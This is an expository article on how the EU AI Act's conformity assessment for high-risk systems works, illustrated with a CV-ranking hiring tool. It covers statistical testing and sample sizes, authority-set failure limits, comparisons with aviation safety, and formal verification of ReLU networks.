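# Continuous monitoring, shadow testing and formal verification as alternatives to one-off compliance checks for AI systems

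## What a one-off conformity assessment checks, and why critics want more

In a conformity assessment, a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. European law has long required one for toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the requirement to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The assessment describes the system at one point in time, and the result stands until the system changes substantially or a certificate lapses.

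Critics' proposals repeatedly call for three other kinds of evidence. Continuous monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system in use against stated limits, with a planned response when the system crosses one. Shadow testing means running a system on live inputs and recording its outputs while nobody acts on them; in medicine this is usually called a silent trial. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement for every input in a defined set. How much any of these would add depends on what the existing procedure already covers, which is easiest to see by following one product through it.

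### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The software extracts structured information from each CV and job description and encodes it as vectors (lists of numbers). It then ranks the applicants into a shortlist by how closely their vectors match the job's. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

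The tool is still high-risk even though a recruiter makes the final decision. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 4 covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or otherwise have no material influence on a decision, so a program that only converted CVs into a common format might be exempt. The exemption never covers profiling of individuals, so a program that ranks people would remain high-risk.

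Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements. The provider must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must also give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the hiring tool, example checks are whether the training data contain enough CVs from older applicants, and whether a recruiter can see why someone scored low and override the score.

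The provider records the evidence for all this in the technical documentation, which Annex IV requires to include the tool's intended purpose, the main design choices, the origin of the data, the metrics, the signed and dated test reports, and the plan for monitoring after release. The provider then carries out the three checks that Annex VI calls internal control. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that how its staff developed the tool and plan to monitor it matches that documentation.

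Under Article 9, the provider tests the system during development, and the assessor reads the results. Annex VI does not require a new test at this stage. If the results satisfy the company, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It may then sell the tool in every member state. Nobody outside the company has to read the file unless an authority later asks for it.

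### Which systems go to an outside body

Other high-risk systems follow different procedures. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures and shows that which one applies depends mainly on why the Act classes a system as high-risk. In the table below, a notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments.

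| System | Procedure | Role of a notified body | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (hiring, education, credit scoring and others) | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
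| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Examines the quality management system and the technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A (medical devices, toys, lifts) | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

Vehicles and aircraft, in Section B of Annex I, stay under their own sectoral law. Machinery joined them in 2026.

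Seven of the eight points in Annex III therefore lead to self-assessment. In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators reasoned that outside assessment should start narrow because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, while stand-alone systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move systems under points 2 to 8 to the notified-body route later.

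Annex VII is the more thorough procedure. The notified body can request further tests or run its own, and it periodically audits the quality management system. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. Still, Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, doubt that the assessment routes suit AI. Their strongest objection concerns products. An AI component in a toy or a lift counts as high-risk only if product law already requires third-party assessment of that product, and they find that relying on product law in this way takes too little account of risks specific to AI.

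The dates in the table were set recently. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. Its recitals cite delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. For some companies, a transitional rule matters more than the delay. If a provider lawfully places a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment unless the design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

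The number of notified bodies now designated under the AI Act is hard to establish. The European Commission's *Article 35* page says the Commission must publish and update a list of them, but a member state needs a notifying authority before it can designate any. On 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, counted nine states that had designated both a notifying and a market surveillance authority, twelve that had partly done so and six that had designated neither. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that medical-device notified bodies had already warned that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the Act. The Omnibus offers some relief by allowing bodies notified under the product laws to assess AI in those products, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the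 AI Act. None of this delays the hiring tool, which does not need a notified body.

### What the Act already requires after release

The Act also requires monitoring after the initial assessment. Article 72 obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", so that they can evaluate whether the systems still comply. The data may come from deployers, who must also monitor the systems and inform the providers. Where relevant, providers must also consider how their systems interact with other AI systems. For the hiring tool, that could include how it handles CVs that applicants wrote with a chatbot.

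Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the Union law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for widespread infringements or disrupted infrastructure. If the provider built the hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, it reports to the Commission's AI Office instead.

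If a hiring tool caused an incident, it would most likely be a violation of fundamental rights through unlawful discrimination. The reporting duty is weak here because discrimination shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. A provider that does not measure this will have little to report.

The Act contains few instructions on how to measure. The Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, as the superseded wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows. The Omnibus replaced that power with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools begin. EU legislators argued in recital 41 that providers could then fit monitoring to their own organisation. They will be able to, but regulators will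 find it harder to compare hiring tools when the plans use different formats and metrics.

Even the starting date of these duties is open to argument. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in Annex I, Section A products. The literal text supports that reading, because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III and both articles are in Chapter IX. But one of the postponed sections contains Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. The transitional rule also exempts systems already on the market, so the two articles apply to very little until the postponed sections take effect.

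The best-known account of how conformity assessment and post-market monitoring fit together is *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021). It predates the final text and analyses the Commission's proposal, in which monitoring was still Article 61. Mökander and colleagues treat both mechanisms as forms of auditing, which they define as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with relevant principles, regulations or norms. They say any audit must establish what is being evaluated, against which metrics, and who does what. The entity can be an organisation or a technical system, and they regard audits of the two as complementary, since a company with exemplary procedures can still release a poor model.

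On this reading, the conformity assessment sets the baseline and monitoring supplies later observations to compare with it. The monitoring plan connects the two, because the provider writes it before release as part of the technical documentation, and the third part of internal control covers it. A weak plan is therefore already a defect in the initial assessment, at least in principle.

Mökander and colleagues thought the proposal was a good starting point but listed seven places where it needed amendment or clarification. Their main requests were to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the institutional safeguards around assessments that rest on internal checks. Five years later, both requests remain largely unmet. The final Act kept internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, and its central requirements still use adjectives where an engineer would expect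 figures.

### The objections

Article 11 obliges the provider to keep the documentation up to date, and a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose, requires a new assessment. The most common complaint, that the file describes a system that no longer exists, is therefore overstated as a point of law. It has more force where the provider does not control the part that changes. Punzi and colleagues examine a hiring tool that uses another company's general-purpose model to parse CVs, represent them and score them. The hiring-tool company is legally responsible for the finished system, but the model's developer holds much of the technical information the company needs as evidence. They find gaps in that information both before and after market entry. The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. The amended Article 25(4) requires the supplier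 of a model to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and a breach can now lead to a fine. Such an agreement can secure access to information the supplier has, but not to the results of tests that nobody has run.

AI agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, are even harder to assess with a one-off check. A recruitment agent may screen CVs, rank candidates, conduct first interviews by chat and draft rejection letters, and its behaviour may change as it accumulates memory. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot at present meet the Act's essential requirements. On that reading, an honest assessor would have to refuse the declaration rather than issue one that soon goes out of date.

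A second objection is that a test result depends on who is in the sample, so a tool that passes can fall short with other applicants even if its software never changes. In an invented example, the provider tests its tool on 1,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, 800 with domestic qualifications and 200 with foreign ones. The tool shortlists 90% of the first group (720 people) and 70% of the second (140), or 86% overall, and passes because the provider has set a minimum of 85%. A hospital group then buys the tool, and half of its qualified applicants have foreign qualifications. Out of 1,000 of these qualified applicants, the tool shortlists 450 with domestic qualifications and 350 with foreign ones, or 80% overall. It now misses the provider's minimum, although the tool is unchanged and the test report is still accurate.

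The Act partly addresses this. Article 10 requires data that reflect the setting where the provider intends the system to operate, and a careful assessor would have asked for the two groups' results separately and seen the 70%. But no provider can foresee every employer, and the assessment includes no step for comparing the test sample with the people who actually apply.

The provider also chose the 85% minimum in the example. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, but neither sets a number. Two companies with identical tools could set limits of 80% and 90% and sign the same declaration, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue over the word "appropriate". Harmonised standards are meant to narrow this gap, but they are late. When Nannini and colleagues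 wrote in April 2026, the standard for quality management systems had completed its public enquiry, but the drafts on accuracy, robustness and bias had not yet reached that stage; the standards bodies were aiming for the last quarter of the year. Official guidance was also provisional. The *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers readers to a European framework for AI conformity assessment that was still in development.

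Another worry is who does the judging. Under Annex VI, the people who declare the tool compliant work for the company that wants to sell it. Outside assessment would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it, because a notified body has a contract with the provider it assesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement too. Better measurement alone does not solve the problem, because a company that would slant a test report could also slant a monitoring dashboard.

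### Why anyone checks before release

The first argument for assessing an AI system before release is that some harm cannot be undone. An applicant whom a CV filter wrongly rejects may win compensation years later, but the job has gone to someone else. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 applications a month and a fault causes it to reject 2% of them wrongly. Even if the first monthly review catches the fault, 200 people will already have lost their chance. A test before release on 1,000 past applications with known correct outcomes would have found about 20 errors without harming anyone. Monitoring relies on real events, so it can detect a fault only after some of them have happened. The harm done by then could be much worse with a surgical robot than with a CV filter.

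Assessment in advance also gives companies and their customers something to rely on. Once harmonised standards exist, a provider's system that follows them will be presumed to comply, and a single declaration covers the whole EU market. If legal status instead followed the latest measurement, the hospital group in the example could find its tool lawful in March and unlawful in April because a different set of people had applied for jobs. Anyone who wants continuous evidence to carry legal weight has to say how long a bad reading may last before it counts, and who decides.

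By signing the declaration, the provider also takes responsibility for compliance before any dispute arises. Without that signature, a provider could blame poor results on the employer's unusual applicants, the employer could blame the software, and both could blame the company whose model the software uses. Monitoring data might eventually show which of them was right, but not who owed the applicant a working system in the first place.

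These arguments strongly support having an assessment but give weaker support to the present one. A check prevents irreversible harm only if it can detect the fault, and under internal control that depends on how thoroughly the provider looked for it. Legal certainty has limited value to an applicant if it covers only whether the file was in order. The responsibility argument is weakened least, because it does not depend on the quality of the tests.

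So it matters whether a proposal would replace the assessment or supplement it. A replacement would let a system onto the market without a prior judgment of conformity, provided that evidence from use stayed within limits. A supplement would keep the declaration and the responsibility that goes with it, but improve the supporting evidence or continue gathering it afterwards. Current EU law permits only a supplement for the hiring tool, because Article 43 requires the assessment before market entry and later monitoring cannot substitute for it. The European standards body ETSI has, however, published a specification for assessing conformity continuously.

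Formal verification and shadow testing can both produce results before release, so a provider can put them in the technical documentation in place of weaker evidence. Article 60 already allows providers to test Annex III systems under real-world conditions before they reach the market. Monitoring starts only when the tool is in use, so it can correct a judgment of conformity but cannot supply the first one. The 85% figure in the hiring example concealed a problem that all three methods share. Before anyone can prove, test or monitor an "appropriate level of accuracy", somebody has to decide what to count, among which applicants, and how many errors are too many.

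## Turning a legal requirement into something that can be tested

Formal verification, shadow testing and monitoring all compare a system's behaviour with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. To prove a property of a neural network, an engineer has to write it as a formula over a defined set of inputs. Staff running a shadow trial have to agree beforehand which recorded outputs count as errors, or they will end up deciding after seeing the results. A monitoring alarm needs a defined limit that triggers it. The AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" is not yet precise enough to be a specification.

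### What "accuracy" leaves open

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, find that applying that phrase requires four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what threshold counts as a pass. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in images of moles, and they start from a news report of an app with "99.8% accuracy". That figure means little because melanoma is so rare. Suppose 200 moles out of 100,000 are melanomas. A program that calls every mole harmless is useless because it finds no cancer, but it is right 99,800 times, so its accuracy is also 99.8%. A program that flags 1,000 moles, including 190 of the melanomas, is useful, but its accuracy is only 99.2% because it makes 820 mistakes (10 missed cancers and 810 false alarms).

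Engineers therefore often report recall, the share of melanomas that a program finds (here 95%), and precision, the share of its alarms that really are melanomas (19%). Raising one usually lowers the other, and the right balance depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary appointment. A developer can build that judgment into the metric by multiplying the penalty for a missed cancer by some factor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this puts a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on one scale, which is ethically controversial. The required performance also depends on the software's job. They argue that the software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly checks of high-risk patients, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

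The Act settles little of this. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained that "accuracy" means a system's capability to perform its task, not the statistical metric of that name. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics, and Article 15 requires it to declare them, with the levels of accuracy, in the instructions for use, so a buyer can see what the provider chose to measure.

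### A complete claim

The hospital group uses the hiring tool to fill nursing posts. Here, "accuracy" has to include reading the CV correctly. If an applicant lists a valid nursing registration and the tool misses it, she drops to the bottom of the ranking. The provider could turn this requirement into a claim with six parts.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, with its prompts and settings and a fixed version of the general-purpose model it calls |
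| Conditions of use | Applications for nursing posts at the group's hospitals, in the mix of languages, formats and countries of training that arrived last year |
| Definition of failure | The CV lists a valid registration and the tool records none |
| Limit | At most 0.5% of applications that list a valid registration |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the test, or as soon as the version or the conditions change |

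deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, defines a similar claim and adds a fallback, the arrangement that takes over when the claim lapses. For the hospital group that could be a recruiter who reads every CV. deVadoss attaches the claim to a deployment, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, so a change to any of these ends it. This matters for a tool that calls another company's model. If the supplier updates the model overnight, the provider no longer has a valid claim in the morning, even if it has not touched its own software.

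The definition of failure is useful only if someone can apply it. Here a reviewer can compare the CV with what the tool recorded, but tired reviewers can miss failures. If they miss half of them, a test that appears to establish a limit of 0.5% really establishes 1%. To choose the expiry date, the provider has to estimate how quickly its conditions change, because last year's CVs can't show how soon applicants will start writing them differently.

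### How many cases a 0.5% limit takes

To test the claim, the provider draws applications at random from the stated conditions, runs the fixed version on them and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 0.5% limit this is 0.995ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 598. So 598 cases without a failure establish the claim at 95% confidence.

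The 95% means that a tool at or above the limit would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, so if many providers test bad tools, some of those tools will pass. It does not mean that this particular tool has a 95% chance of being good enough.

When failures do occur, the provider calculates an upper confidence bound: the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of happening. deVadoss uses the exact binomial version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the provider finds three failures in 1,000 applications. The observed rate is 0.3%, comfortably under the limit, but the upper bound is about 0.77%. The test has not established the claim, although it has not refuted it either. At the same observed rate the provider would need roughly 3,700 cases, since 11 failures in 3,700 give an upper bound of 0.49%. The smallest samples that establish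 the 0.5% limit are these:

| Failures found | Cases needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 0% |
| 1 | 947 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 1,549 | 0.19% |
| 11 | about 3,640 | 0.30% |

The shortest test, which allows no failures in 598 cases, is cheap, but good systems often fail it. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.3% has only a 17% chance of passing. If the provider plans 3,640 cases and allows 11 failures, the same tool passes about 59% of the time. A provider whose tool is only slightly better than the limit therefore has to pay for a much larger test or improve the tool.

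It also has to decide the test plan before it starts. Suppose it plans 598 cases, finds one failure and decides to carry on to 947. A tool exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### The price of a guarantee for each group

All these figures concern the average applicant. Suppose 1% of the applicants registered in the Philippines. A random sample of 598 will contain about six of them, and six cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group. To make the same claim about this group, the provider needs 598 applicants from it. It would have to draw about 59,800 applications at random to get that many on average, and about 64,000 to be 95% sure of getting them.

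deVadoss calculates how badly an overall test can mislead. In one invented case, a system fails 2% of the time for most people but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the traffic, and the limit is 5%. An overall test on 400 cases approves the system 85% of the time, and a test on 1,600 cases approves it almost always. The larger sample makes approval more likely because the average, 2.1%, really is below the limit. A test with a good chance of approving an acceptable group on its own results would take 31,200 randomly drawn cases.

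A provider can avoid most of this burden by seeking out 598 members of the group and testing them directly. That is easy for country of registration, which is on the CV, but hard for ethnicity or disability, which usually are not. If the provider wants to be 95% confident about all ten groups together, a standard correction requires 99.5% confidence for each, and the failure-free sample rises from 598 to 1,058 per group. Testing combinations of characteristics is harder still. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a developer who wants test data balanced by gender, ethnicity, age and medical outcome together needs either a very large dataset or a compromise. The usual compromise keeps each characteristic in proportion but not their combinations, so poor results for, say, Black women can go unnoticed.

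### When the sample does not support the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of several images from one patient. A developer who wants to know how the software will perform on new patients may have to split the data by patient, not by image. Similarly, suppose 600 CVs come from 30 recruitment agencies, 20 from each, and every agency uses its own template. If the template alone determines whether the tool succeeds, the provider has in effect tested only 30 cases. Thirty successes give an upper bound of 9.5%, rather than 0.5%. Real dependence is usually weaker. With a correlation of 0.1 between CVs from the same agency, a common rule of thumb from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. The 600 CVs then count as about 207 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1.4%.

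A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. If the provider leaves out scanned CVs and these make up 1% of real applications, the tool could fail on every one and exceed the limit through them alone. deVadoss proves that when a sample covers every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, the error in the overall failure rate is at most the share of traffic assigned to the wrong categories, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest category failure rates. In the earlier hiring example, foreign qualifications made up 20% of the test sample but 50% of the hospital group's applicants, so 30% of the traffic was in the wrong category. The tool's results for the two groups differed by 20 percentage points, and multiplying 0.3 by 20 gives six points, exactly the drop from 86% to 80%.

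The bound also shows why a company might misdescribe its conditions of use. Declaring a larger share of easy cases than it handles makes the test easier to pass without changing the tool, and deVadoss proposes penalties for companies whose declared mix differs from their actual traffic.

### Letting an authority choose the limit

So far the provider has chosen its own limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a competent authority set it instead. In the first of two stages, the authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of inputs, ε, within which the system must behave consistently. For a camera, the domain might include glare and sensor noise; for a text system, differences in phrasing and formatting. Regulators would define the domain together with developers, who know what inputs to expect. In the second stage, the developer runs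 a statistical test called RoMA, which estimates how often small random changes to an input alter a network's answer. The system receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

This separation is the best part of the proposal. Engineers cannot derive δ from the system, just as they cannot derive a speed limit from a car. Levy and Perl make the same comparison, noting that a speed limit reflects the number of accidents a society implicitly tolerates in return for mobility. Once the authority has published both values, an outsider can repeat the test without seeing inside the model and either confirm or refute the certificate, which is possible for few statements in a technical file.

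The statistical part is less new. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) had already called for a defined application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and tests on independent random samples. The paper draws on a certification scheme that the inspection company TÜV Austria developed with two Austrian research partners and tried out in pilot projects.

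Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an automatic emergency brake. They divide the total risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. Applied to the hiring tool, this method could allow 0.2% failures on ordinary CVs, which make up 90% of the traffic, and 3% on scanned ones, which make up the rest. The total would be 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%, just inside the 0.5% limit. People who send scanned CVs would then face fifteen times the risk of those who send ordinary ones, so the authority would need to set a ceiling for each condition as well as for the total. The braking example is still a plan, and Levy and Perl leave measuring a real system's failure rate to future work.

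### Why aviation's numbers do not transfer easily

For the brake, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed one in a billion hours. AI regulators often have nothing similar to start from. Levy and Perl acknowledge that tasks that used to depend on human instinct, such as emergency triage, have no accident record from which to derive a limit.

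Aircraft makers can calculate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from the failure rates of parts and from redundancy, instead of testing for a billion hours. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation does not work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same faults. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that even when versions are written separately, experiments cannot justify assuming that they fail independently at such low rates. They also found that measuring the reliability of life-critical software statistically would require an infeasible amount of testing.

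According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on system safety, the agency began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, as aircraft gained more safety-critical functions. It intended the numbers to supplement engineering judgment. For highly integrated systems, including software, the FAA and manufacturers also rely on development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Following DO-178C, the aviation software standard, does not produce a failure rate for a program. Regulators therefore rely heavily on a controlled process for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI system. This is closer to the AI Act's approach than Levy and Perl's comparison suggests.

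The required sample sizes also limit what testing can show. Establishing a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion cases without a failure, even with the exact binomial method. If each case is an hour of driving, that is about 525,000 years for one car. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that they acknowledge is conservative, which would require more than 10¹⁸ cases. They would also have to convert units, since their test measures failures per altered image and the limit applies per hour. Testing can feasibly establish a 0.5% limit for a hiring tool but not a limit of one in a billion, so a regulator who wants that level of safety will also need evidence about the design.

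### Who has the standing to choose

The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires measures that leave a residual risk which "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who makes that judgment. Under internal control, the provider does. The draft European standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also leaves this judgment to providers. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Later standards may say more about measurement. The quality management standard has been published, according to the Luxembourg government's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), but those on risk management and bias were still drafts in July. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work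 on a separate part about accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to guide procedure and leave the hard value judgments to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies.

There is a practical case for letting providers set their own limits, since high-risk systems do too many different jobs for any single metric or threshold to suit them all, and each provider knows its own system best. But providers also profit from lenient limits, and the people who bear the errors have no say. Levy and Perl argue that neither engineers nor self-certification should settle the matter. They call for structured public deliberation, which they say no major jurisdiction has yet undertaken, but their framework does not specify how to conduct it. Authorities that are still being set up could hardly choose limits for every product, but they could do so for a few common uses and require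 providers to publish and defend their limits for the rest.

Some lawyers would approach the question without a fixed number. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on proportionality and on the safety-law principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, and offers criteria for matching controls to the severity and uncertainty of a risk. A tool with a 0.4% failure rate meets a 0.5% limit, but it fails the "reasonably practicable" test if a week's work would bring the rate down to 0.1%. A published limit therefore works better as a maximum than as a target. Article 9 similarly requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

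### What a failure rate leaves out

Levy and Perl exclude fairness and explainability from their certificate, but fairness can be partly measured by comparing groups. In the earlier hiring test, the 20-point gap between applicants with domestic and foreign qualifications has a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 27 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A provider could write a limit on this gap into its claim. Whether the gap is unlawful discrimination depends on whether it disadvantages a protected group and whether the employer can justify it. More test cases would narrow the interval but would not settle either question.

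Other fundamental rights fit the format even less well. The CEN-CENELEC draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with them, and the standards committee is preparing a separate report on assessing the impact on those rights. A provider can count how often its tool gives rejected applicants a reason, but the count does not show whether the reason helps anyone contest the decision. An acceptable failure rate also means something different here than it does for a machine part, because an applicant whom the tool has unlawfully rejected has the same complaint whether it wrongs one person in 200 or one in 20,000.

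## Proving properties of a neural network

A test on 598 CVs can show that failures are rare, but it cannot rule one out for the next applicant. A proof covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value may rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible versions of the picture, a number with more than 1,400 digits. No test could try them all, but a verifier (a program that searches for proofs about a network) can often determine in under two minutes whether the network fails on any of them.

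### The query and its possible answers

A verification query consists of a set of allowed inputs, a network and a description of forbidden outputs. The verifier looks for an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output. Any such input is a counterexample, and an outsider can confirm it by running the network once. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it can do neither, or runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

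Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, express the same question as a precondition on the input x and a postcondition on the output f(x). Whenever x satisfies the precondition, f(x) must satisfy the postcondition. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that a model's output does not change when a given input is altered within a stated limit. For the picture above, the precondition allows every picture within one brightness step of the original, and the postcondition requires the same label for all of them. Other queries cover wider regions or compare two runs of a network. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could ask whether an extra year of experience can ever lower an applicant's score. This requires two copies of the scoring network in one query. VNN-LIB 2.0, a standard query format released in 2026, can express such a query directly.

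A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. An incomplete verifier fails to prove some properties that hold, but an unsound one can certify a dangerous network. Complete methods often take too long to finish, so in practice they also return "unknown" when they reach a time limit.

### A network with two neurons

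Most networks in this field use a function called ReLU, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. For example, a network might have one input x, two neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. The property is true because y is the distance of x from zero, which never exceeds 1 in this range. A verifier has to establish this from the formula.

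The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a y between 0 and 2, and because 2 is more than 1.5, the answer is "unknown". The bound is sound but loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs, when an output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

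Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes it. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs zero and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the property holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, discards every part of the problem where the bounds already satisfy the requirement, and splits the remaining parts again. It also tests individual inputs in case one is a counterexample. If the requirement had been y at most 0.8, splitting could never have proved it, but a single test at x = 0.9 would have refuted it.

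The number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n neurons that could do either has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting the input range has the same problem when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, but doing this for each of the picture's 3,072 values produces 2³⁰⁷². Verifiers therefore tend to split the inputs when there are only a few, and the neurons when the input is an image.

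Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case. The best-known NP-complete problem is deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A simple procedure converts any such formula into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such formula quickly.

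This result concerns the worst case, and many queries in practice are much easier. The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them. Good bounds let a verifier discard most branches without exploring them. The verifier also doesn't need to split on a neuron whose input is certainly positive or certainly negative, so the amount of computation depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many remain undecided over the chosen set of inputs.

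### Constraint solving and the aircraft networks

One family of complete methods treats verification as solving a set of constraints. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) explains that a property is false exactly when the equations describing the program and the negation of the property have a common solution. For the two-neuron network, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), y = p + q, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

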